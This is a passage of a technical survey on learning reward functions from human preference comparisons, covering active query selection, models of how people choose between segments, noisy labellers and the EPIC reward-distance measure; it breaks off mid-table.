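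Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal in 2017 for rewards that are weighted sums of features. After an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that guess gave to the answer, and the volume removed is the total weight lost. The method calculates this loss for both possible answers and picks the pair whose smaller loss is largest. This works well when people make no mistakes, because the best pair then splits the guesses in half. With noisy answers it has a flaw, as pair 2 shows. If the two segments are identical, every guess gives each answer a probability of 50% and loses half its weight whatever the person chooses. The pair therefore gets the highest possible score, although the answer leaves the relative probabilities of the guesses unchanged.

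Information gain avoids this by subtracting the noise:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the true reward were known. For pair 2, both are one bit, so the gain is zero. Pairs 3 and 4 have the same variance, but pair 4 has more than twice the gain because the person answers it more reliably.

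The best pair to ask about depends on the assumed pattern of human mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, only near-ties are hard. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two items have too little in common to compare. Their model represents a person's taste as a point in a space of items, with noise that grows with an item's distance from that point. The two items in the most informative pair then lie on opposite sides of the current estimate, at a moderate distance, along the direction in which the estimate is least certain. Their method calculates this pair directly instead of scoring every pair in a large pool. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the method selected existing pairs close to the calculated one. It predicted a user's choices about as well as scoring every pair did, in much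 less time.

For a neural network, drawing plausible guesses from the posterior takes the most computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions. To find these directions, they train the network on eight labelled pairs, save snapshots of its parameters during training, and take the main directions in which the snapshots differ. They represent the belief about the reward as a normal distribution over these directions and update it after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate from one noisy measurement at a time.

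Zhou and Biyik compared this with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 tasks involving simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each method got 60 more comparisons from a pool of 150,000 pairs, with 5% to 15% of the labels wrong. The score was how well the learned reward predicted the answers to 3,000 test pairs, averaged over the whole course of questioning. The table gives the improvement from choosing questions by information gain instead of at random:

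| Source of the guesses | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subspace of 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Normal distribution around the best-fitting network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Posterior samples of the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble benefited most from choosing its questions. The subspace method gained almost nothing from choosing, but it was already much better with random questions. Going by these averages, it scored about 0.04 higher with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, so learning better from each answer helped more here than asking better questions.

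Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards learned from chosen questions. All five methods led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward, so the differences in the table had little effect on behaviour. When a crowd of real people provided the labels, none of the methods predicted the answers well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the mixture of preferences in the crowd.

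### Optimal design and near-ties

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, statisticians can choose questions without sampling guesses at the weights. Let z be the difference between the features of two segments, and p the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. The comparison adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how tightly the answers constrain the weights. The margin of error on the reward gap of any pair z is proportional to √(zᵀF⁻¹z). A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of F, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest margin of error.

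Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that both designs consider how wide a margin is but ignore where it lies. If the estimated gap of a pair is 3 ± 1, the order is already clear. If it is 0.1 ± 0.3, the order is still open, even though the margin is narrower. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

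This gives −2 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

Zhao and Jun work out the greedy rule's saving in a simple case with d weights, where each question tests one weight and all the weights are 1 except one small weight of size ε. A G-optimal method spreads its questions almost evenly, so it keeps testing the large weights until it has settled the small one, and it needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². The greedy rule stops testing each weight once its sign is clear, and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 15 weights and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 1,500 and 115, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm whose label count depends on how close the pairs in the actual problem are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They prove that the main term of this count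 is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, as long as no reward gap is too large.

On a public set of human choices between chatbot responses, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives, including random selection. The experiment fitted only a linear reward on top of a frozen language model, with questions selected in batches of 50. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap, started slowly and nearly caught up. When the learned rewards were used to pick the best of eight responses, the greedy rule still scored highest on average under two other reward models, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

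Uncertainty sampling can fail by concentrating on near-ties, as it did in a synthetic test by Zhao and Jun. They built 100 pairs with 15 features, and 40 of the pairs were near-ties that all depended on the same direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling mostly selected these 40 and collected too little information about the other directions, so it could not settle the order of many easy pairs. The test allowed about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, which gives an idea of how many it takes to try to get every near-tie right.

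Training a policy may not require that much precision. If a policy picks the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ by 0.01, it loses only 0.01 of reward. Zhao and Jun reply that a measure based on the best output ignores mistakes among the others. A reward function that correctly puts the best of three responses first can still rank the other two in the wrong order. This matters if the policy will sometimes have to choose between those two, or if training uses their scores.

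### Asking only about what changes behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to information gain in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Information gain counts uncertainty about every weight equally, although some weights affect only a few behaviours and many settings of the weights lead to the same behaviour. Wilde and colleagues (2020) had proposed finding two plausible reward functions where acting on the wrong one would lead to poor behaviour, and asking the person to choose between the best behaviour under each. This requires a way to compute the best behaviour for any reward function, which is often impractical.

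Ellis and colleagues' rule needs no such computation:

1. Pick a measure of how similar two reward functions are in their effects, for example how similarly they rank a set of runs from the setting where the policy will work.
2. For each candidate pair of segments, consider both possible answers and update the belief about the reward for each.
3. Calculate the expected similarity of two reward functions drawn from the updated belief.
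4. Ask about the pair for which the expected similarity is highest, averaged over the two answers.

Once all the remaining guesses about the reward weights have the same effects, more questions add nothing, even if the weights are still uncertain. To save time, the program draws one set of guesses per question and reweights it for each candidate pair.

In one experiment by Ellis and colleagues, a simulated robot had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon. The questions showed one make of robot arm, but the learned reward was for another. They tested three versions of their rule, each with a different similarity measure, and every version learned faster than information gain on all three measures. Across their experiments, the improvement was as large as 85%. However, the labels came from a script that was right about 95% of the time, and the reward functions had at most 15 weights. They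 left extending the method to large neural networks for later work.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines information gain with comparing best behaviours. It draws reward functions from the current belief, keeps the ones that differ most, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories whose comparison has the highest information gain. It also searches for environments in which these reward functions lead to different trajectories, for instance by changing the surface of a road or moving the objects on a table.

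With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true reward passed 0.95 within 4 questions on a version of Lunar Lander and within 10 on a task where a robot carries coffee across a cluttered table. On a street map, the correlation ended at 0.906 after about 16 questions. A baseline modelled on the 2017 loop, which shows users slight variations of the current policy's behaviour, stopped improving at around 0.6.

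Tung and colleagues also tested 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The researchers told them which behaviour to prefer, so there was a true reward to compare with. The median correlations were:

| Questions | Table | Street map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best trajectories of rival rewards, in designed surroundings | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
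| Varied behaviour of the current policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant for the table task. In the street-map simulation, random trajectories in random surroundings had done about as well as the full method. But people found them harder to judge, a drawback that tests with a scripted labeller can't measure. They rated the ease of choosing at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 6 for the designed questions.

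Six questions are enough here because the reward has only four or five weights and somebody has already chosen the right features. The correlation measures only the reward, and in the gridworld and street-map tests from 2025, the same approach improved the reward far more than the policy.

### Learning more from the same answers

Allowing a third answer, such as a tie, raises the limit from 1 bit to 1.58 bits per comparison. People can also give useful information without extra effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers how strong a preference is from signs such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when they have a clear favourite. If somebody prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds, the reward gap between A and B is probably larger.

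Response times also depend on the person and the task, so the method compares them only within groups, such as the answers of one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and tries to fit rewards whose gaps follow that ranking. The method uses only the order of the times, so one very slow answer can't distort the fit. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the same fit can include answers with and without response times.

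On synthetic data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to perform equally well. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the times. But a formula generated these times from the true reward gaps, with varying amounts of noise, so real response times may contain less information about preferences.

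### Choosing comparisons for language models

Results for language models conflict on whether it helps to choose which responses to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system that makes this choice, matched or beat fixed ways of building a preference data set while using as little as one-sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing.

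Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their four language models had up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, the program selected some pairs, another model labelled them, and the policy trained on the labels. To select pairs, the program first kept the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then kept the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The alternative was to draw pairs at random.

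Selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random did not significantly improve the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting version, and a round took about 20 times as long. Selection did help preserve accuracy on general benchmarks when Gemma 2B trained to avoid harmful responses. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on which model labelled the pairs, compared with a change of less than half a point with selected pairs. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

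The two studies get their responses from different sources. *ActiveUltraFeedback* chooses among responses from many language models, whose quality varies widely, so a random pair can easily be a poor use of a label. In the other study, all the responses came from the policy being trained. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs suit the policy well in this case, and that a pretrained model needs little steering. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also uses its comparisons to build a data set for later training, whereas the other study updates the policy after every round.

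Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, and it is nearly the opposite of information gain, because a large predicted difference means the model already gives one answer a high probability. So their result doesn't rule out a benefit from other rules. Zhao and Jun found such a benefit on chatbot data, although with a much simpler reward function and a fixed pool of pairs.

A twentyfold increase in computing time is hard to justify when another model can label comparisons cheaply, but it could be worthwhile if each label takes a doctor ten minutes.

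## When people do not choose the way the model assumes

Most scripted labellers choose between segments by their true return, as the fitting procedure assumes. People may instead judge a segment by something other than the reward inside it, and then the fitted reward function can be wrong however many comparisons they make. Tests that use these scripted labellers leave out this source of error.

### Reward collected or shortfall

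The usual assumption is called the *partial return* model, because people supposedly compare only the part of the return that falls within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a *regret* model instead, in which people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the best return available from state s onwards. If actions have no random effects, the shortfall of a segment is

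shortfall = V\*(start) − (reward collected + V\*(end))

and the chance of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(shortfall₂ − shortfall₁).

Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is 5 steps away, so V\*(start) is −5. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it:

| Segment | Reward collected | V\*(end) | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
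| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts that people are indifferent. The regret model predicts that 98% prefer the approach, since σ(4) is 0.98.

The partial return and regret models can also predict opposite preferences. A car speeding towards a wall has not yet lost any reward, while a car that escapes a crash with a scrape has. Partial return therefore favours the first segment, and regret favours the second. The models agree if both segments have the same start, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because V\* then does not affect the comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compares whole runs instead of segments to avoid testing its method on labels from a doubtful model of people. This makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

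When chance is involved, a bad decision can turn out well, as when someone buys a winning lottery ticket. Under the regret model, people judge a decision by its average result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish this from a third model, *change in expected return*, under which people judge what actually happened. The human data from 2022 cannot show which of these two models people follow, because the data come from a game without chance, where the two models are identical.

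### Human labels and mismatched models

Knox and colleagues taught 143 people the delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of three-step segments. They kept the 1,812 preferences of the 50 people who passed a comprehension test and never preferred hitting a sheep, which costs $50. Given the true reward, the partial return model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.62, and the regret model with 0.57. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69.

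A more flexible model, with separate weights for V\*(start), the reward collected and V\*(end), reached a loss of 0.55. With the weight on collected reward set to 1, the weight was −0.53 on the start and 0.94 on the end. The regret model sets these two weights to −1 and 1, and the partial return model sets both to 0. So people gave almost as much weight to where a segment ended as to the reward it collected, and about half as much to where it began. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as the 2017 experiments did, improved none of the predictions. The researchers deliberately picked many pairs on which the regret and partial return models disagree, so the difference in loss between those two is probably larger than it would be on random pairs.

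Rewards fitted to these labels led to near-optimal policies under both models with about 180 labels or more. With 18 to 91 labels, the regret model did so more often. The difference was much larger in the first batch of 1,437 preferences, where the policy from the partial return fit scored −12.7 and the policy from the regret fit scored 0.999, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is optimal. This gap came mostly from how the pairs were constructed rather than from how people choose. Both segments in every pair had the same number of steps before any ending, so adding a constant to the reward at each step did not change the partial return model's predictions, even though that constant determines whether finishing is worthwhile. Including pairs in which one segment ended early resolved this ambiguity.

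Knox and colleagues also generated 100 random small environments, with different maps and rewards. In each, both models labelled the same pairs of random three-step segments, and each was then fitted to its own labels. The table gives the number of environments in which the resulting policy was near-optimal:

| Comparisons | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 52 | 66 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
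| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Regret labels are therefore more useful even when both assumptions are correct. The researchers also swapped the labels, and each model did worse on the other's labels than on its own. Fitting the partial return model to regret labels worked better than fitting the regret model to partial return labels, so regret may be the riskier assumption if people follow neither model closely.

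The regret model is also harder to use because the optimal value function, V\*, depends on the reward, so the fitting procedure needs a new V\* for every reward function it tries. Knox and colleagues approximated V\* from policies computed in advance, 70 of them for the delivery game, but finding suitable policies for a complex task may be difficult. *SP3O* (2026), which learns from segment preferences without a reward model, uses a choice model that falls between regret and partial return, and notes that most existing work assumes partial return.

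Another option is to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing participants each segment's partial return or regret, training them to follow one of the models, and rewording the question. The first two brought choices close to whichever model the researchers wanted. But showing the numbers requires knowing the true reward, and trained participants did not keep following the model in a new game, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question is the easiest change, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

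### When the fitted function is an advantage

Suppose that people follow the regret model and the experimenter fits partial return anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the result approximates the *optimal advantage function* A\*, not the reward. The optimal advantage of an action is 0 if the action is the best available, and otherwise it is minus the return that the action gives up. Without chance,

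A\*(s, a) = r + V\*(next state) − V\*(s)

The shortfall of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, so the regret model is the partial return model with A\* in place of r. The fitting procedure minimises the same loss for both models, but the fitted numbers are interpreted as advantages in the regret model and as rewards in the partial return model. In the five-step example, a first step towards the goal and a first step away both have a true reward of −1, but the step towards has an advantage of −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 and the step away has an advantage of −1 − 6 + 5 = −2.

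Using the exact A\* as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a policy maximises its total by always taking the best action, as it would under the true reward. This is a case of *potential shaping*, which adds the change in some function of the state to a reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the function is V\*, and a mistake lowers the shaped reward at once instead of many steps later. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward, averaged over 100 environments. This may also help to explain why people's labels worked so well on Enduro in 2017, when the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Training isn't strictly needed, because picking the action with the highest advantage already gives the best policy.

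Errors in the fitted function cause the harm, especially the undetermined constant. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every step in the example. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so each round trip earns 1, and a policy trained on these numbers goes back and forth without ever finishing. Picking the action with the highest fitted advantage would still lead straight to the goal, because adding a constant to every action does not change their order. In a task that should continue indefinitely, a negative constant can make ending the task score higher than continuing.

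Knox and colleagues compared these two uses of the fitted function in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons. Performance differed in only 75 runs. They predicted which use would do better from whether some loop (a path back to its starting state) had a positive total, and 73 of the 75 runs matched the prediction. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. So treating the advantage as a reward is usually harmless, but when it fails, the policy may never finish the task.

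A partial remedy is to include imaginary steps after the end of a run, with their reward fixed at 0. This moves the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0. Shifting the values so that the maximum in every state is exactly 0 removed the difference in performance. Knox and colleagues advise against this shift because it could change the best policy if people's choices do follow partial return.

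For a language model that gives a single response, reading the score as a reward or as an advantage leads to the same policy, which prefers the response with the highest score. The distinction matters more in a conversation with several turns. The chat systems that Knox and colleagues discuss were trained to maximise the score of each response separately. This ignores a response's effect on later turns if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, which already includes that effect.

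### Limited attention

So far, people have noticed everything relevant in both segments. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who may miss some of it. In this model, the reward r is what a person would assign after taking everything relevant into account, and the log-odds of choosing i over j, meaning ln(p/(1 − p)), are

default + attention × (rᵢ − rⱼ)

Attention is a number of at least 0 that can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences unrelated to the intended criterion, such as the order of the options or a liking for a familiar format. Suppose people choose response A over response B 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. At least three explanations fit:

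| Default | Attention | True gap between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose 55% of comparisons favour response A over response B. The two responses may be nearly equal. A may also be much better in a way that people rarely notice, for instance because B contains a subtle error, or B may be better while A looks more familiar. A Bradley-Terry fit always treats the responses as nearly equal, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the 55% more precise. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly. A larger network therefore does not help, and a Bayesian prior can only favour one explanation by assumption.

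If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, all the log-odds scale by the same factor and the ranking does not change. Uneven attention can put a worse item above a better one. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. In each pair, the majority chooses the better item. But if each pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.20 for A and 1.28 for B. It therefore ranks B above A, with fitted scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

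No set of scores can reproduce these three percentages, so checking for such inconsistencies can reveal some attention problems. Xing ran such a check on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. Pooling voters with different tastes could also cause the pattern. The check would miss a consistent default, such as a general liking for concise answers, because it adds to the score of every concise answer.

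Separating the three quantities requires either an assumption or another kind of data. The simplest assumption, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit makes, is that attention is equal and there are no defaults. Showing every pair in both orders cancels a default that depends only on position, but not one that depends on content. An experimenter who knows the true reward, as in a toy test, can measure attention directly by comparing people's choices with the true reward gaps.

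Xing used data of this last kind, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, 31,854 times in total. The effect of a given gap on the log-odds varied sixfold between people. Choices indicated which bar was closer but gave almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits). Response times gave 0.035 bits about the size, falling on average from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. This supports collecting response times, as the ResponseRank method does. But people could see the differences between these bars. Someone who overlooks an error in a long answer may respond as slowly as for a real tie, or quickly and confidently, so response times may not indicate the size of differences that people miss. Giving people more time or better tools to check the answers addresses that problem more directly.

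Low attention also increases the number of labels needed, even when the level of attention is known. When the choice probabilities are close to 50%, the number of labels needed to tell which of two items is better grows in proportion to 1/attention², so reducing attention to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many labels.

### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Scripts can imitate some human failings. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six labellers:

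| Labeller | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher return |
| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the opposite of Oracle's answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments have a low return |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

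They tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One method was an updated version of the 2017 system. The other, PEBBLE, first trains the policy to explore widely without any reward, so that the early questions show varied behaviour. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot task, Skip and Equal led to better policies than Oracle did, so a labeller who declines to choose may be more useful than one who always chooses.

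All six labellers judge a segment only by the rewards inside it, so a method can pass all these tests and still fail with people who follow the regret model or overlook important differences. In a gridworld, an experimenter can test for the regret problem by computing V\*, generating labels from the regret model and fitting a partial-return model to them, as Knox and colleagues did.

The Skip labeller also has only one reason for declining to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that people may decline because two goals conflict, as when one car is faster and the other safer. Experimenters usually discard such answers. Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict and fit a separate reward for each goal. They prove that the loss can then no longer be convex, so the fitting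 procedure may not find the best solution.

Later work has focused on wrong labels. *RIME* (2024) reuses several of the B-Pref labellers and is designed to limit the influence of comparisons that look mistaken. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a trust value for each labeller and multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by that value. The value is positive for reliable labellers, near 0 for those who answer at random, and negative for those who consistently prefer the worse segment, so the method can reverse their answers and learn from them. When most labellers were reliable and the rest gave reversed answers, the method outperformed PEBBLE and RIME on four simulated robot tasks.

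Trust resembles attention in Xing's model, but it is assigned to each person instead of each pair, so it cannot correct for an error that everyone overlooks. Reversing the reward and every trust value together also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from the labels alone which group is reliable. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most labellers are reliable. In synthetic tests where that was true, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. If most labellers gave reversed answers, the method could train a policy to do the opposite of the task.

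## Measuring how far the recovered reward is from the true one

An experimenter who knows the true reward could average the absolute difference between it and the learned reward, but this average can overstate or understate how much the errors affect behaviour. If the learned reward in a one-step task adds 10 to every output, the average difference is 10, even though both rewards favour the same outputs. If two outputs have true rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 and the learned reward swaps them, the average difference is only 0.02, but a policy trained on the learned reward picks the worse output every time. A useful measure has to weigh differences by their effect on behaviour rather than their size.

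### Scale, constants and shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy. If outputs b and c have rewards of 0.5 and 0.9, doubling them gives 1.0 and 1.8, so c is still better and people who choose without error still choose it. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of people who prefer c rises from 60% to 69%, because the gap has grown from 0.4 to 0.8. The experimenter can therefore infer the scale from choice frequencies, but only if they know how noisy the choices are.

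Adding a constant to the reward for each step does not change how policies rank in a task that never ends, since every policy collects the constant equally often, but it can change the ranking when runs can end early. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and two routes reach the destination in 3 and 5 moves, for returns of −3 and −5. With 2 added to every move, the returns become 3 and 5, so the longer route has the higher return. Comparisons between segments of equal length, like those in the first batch of delivery-game labels, cannot detect the constant, but comparing the two complete routes would. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that when runs from the same state can differ in length, even unlimited partial-return labels may fail to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

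With discounting, the potential shaping described earlier takes this form, where Φ is any function of the state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that no choice of Φ changes the best policies. In a small example without discounting, each move earns −1, the agent starts three squares from the destination, and Φ is −0.5 for each square of remaining distance. With Φ included, a step towards the destination earns −0.5 and a step away earns −1.5.

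| Comparison | True returns | Shaped returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct run against a run with one step in the wrong direction | −3 and −5 | −1.5 and −3.5 |
| One step towards against one step away | −1 and −1 | −0.5 and −1.5 |

Summing the shaping terms along a run adds and subtracts each intermediate state's Φ once, leaving only the values at the two ends. Both complete runs gain 1.5, so the gap between them stays at 2. The single steps end in different places, so their gap grows from 0 to 1, and the predicted share of people who prefer the step towards the destination rises from 50% to 73%. Shaping therefore affects comparisons between segments but not between complete runs with the same start and end.

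### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the reward would remain unknown if people made infinitely many comparisons according to their return:

| Comparisons | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry choices between segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
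| Bradley-Terry choices between complete runs | Shaping in which Φ is the same at every starting state, and rewards that no run can reach |
| Error-free choices between segments | The scale, rewards of impossible transitions and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |

Here a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. The result for segments of any length is so strong because it allows people to compare a single transition with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If they prefer the transition 73% of the time, its reward must be 1. Experimenters who show only segments of equal length can't make this comparison with a known return.

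A labeller whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. Suppose a run ends after a single reward, which can be 0, 0.6 or 1. A certain 0.6 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 1. Error-free choices between the outcomes give only their order, and rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 have the same order but make the coin toss better. The rate of mistakes would distinguish the two cases, because people confuse outcomes more often when the gap in reward is small, but this works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. Asking people to compare the gambles themselves would also distinguish the cases. Skalse and colleagues show that such answers leave only the scale, shaping with equal Φ at the starting states, and unreachable rewards undetermined.

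Detecting shaping from comparisons between segments also depends on people judging the segments by partial return. If people follow the regret model instead, shaping does not affect their choices, because it does not change the optimal advantage function.

Two rewards can also differ harmlessly when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for left and 2 for right have the same average as 1 for each, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. The difference matters if the environment changes so that the action always leads right. They prove that when the data determine only such averages, the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Partial-return comparisons avoid this problem because the person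 judges what actually happened, but it remains under the regret model, where the person judges an action by its average result.

An experimenter therefore has to decide how closely the learned reward must match the true one. A learned reward that swaps the second- and third-best of three states still leads the policy to the best one. But if a later version of the environment blocks that state, the policy goes to the worst of the three. A test that checks only the best policy in the original environment would miss this error.

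### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by scale, added constants and shaping. It is computed in two steps and needs no trained policy.

The first is canonicalisation, which converts all rewards that differ only by shaping into the same function:

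C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, each picked independently. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′ and subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which cancels Φ at both states. The last term removes what remains of Φ.

For example, suppose the true reward is 0 everywhere, γ is 0.9, and there are two equally common states with Φ = 0 and Φ = 10. Shaping gives the step from the first state to the second a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The average shaped reward is 4.5 for leaving the first state, −5.5 for leaving the second and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for that step is then 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, the same as for the unshaped reward.

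The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it into the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The experimenter chooses a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each transition counts toward the correlation.

In a one-step task there is no next state to value, so canonicalisation just subtracts the average reward for each prompt. This matters when there are several prompts. Suppose one prompt has two outputs with true rewards of 0 and 1, and another has two outputs with true rewards of 5 and 6. A learned reward that gives 5 and 6 to the first pair and 0 and 1 to the second ranks the outputs correctly within each prompt, which is all a policy needs. But the raw true and learned rewards have a correlation of −0.92 and a distance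 of 0.98. After subtracting each prompt's average, the distance is 0.

The four-output example has only one prompt, so the correlation takes care of the average and the weighting is the only choice left. With the starting probabilities as weights, the true reward has a mean of 0.421 and a variance of 0.0717, the learned reward has a mean of 0.431 and a variance of 0.0731, and their covariance is 0.0674. The correlation is 0.0674/√(0.0717 × 0.0731), or about 0.93. Other weights give very different results:

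| Weights | Weight on d | Correlation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probabilities | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Average of the two | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

The learned reward looks nearly right or nearly useless depending on how much weight d receives. Weighting outputs by their starting probabilities is reasonable for judging the reward on outputs the policy already produces. Equal weights are better for anticipating what the policy might produce after training, since the learned reward scores d highest.

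Gleave and colleagues prove a bound that makes the role of coverage explicit. If D is the EPIC distance and both policies are optimal for their own rewards, then

regret ≤ 16K‖r‖₂D/(1 − γ)

‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards, and K is the largest ratio between how often either policy uses a transition and how often the coverage distribution includes it. A policy that always outputs d gives K = 100 with the starting probabilities and K = 4 with equal weights. The bound is more than 20 in both cases, although no policy can lose more than 0.9 here. It guarantees that the regret goes to 0 as the distance does under fixed coverage, but it is too loose to predict the regret from a distance of 0.18.

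The bound holds even if the environment's transitions change. On a three-by-three grid, two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 had the same best policy when moves always succeeded. When the floor was slippery, the best policy under one of the rewards took a lower-reward row to stay away from a cliff. An experimenter who tested only the policy on the ordinary floor could have concluded that the two rewards were equivalent.

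Gleave and colleagues also tested learned rewards in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They sampled transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both, and trained a policy on each reward. They designed the reward called *Mirage* in the table to make the measure fail. It is identical to the true reward except at a spot behind the wall, far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

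| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
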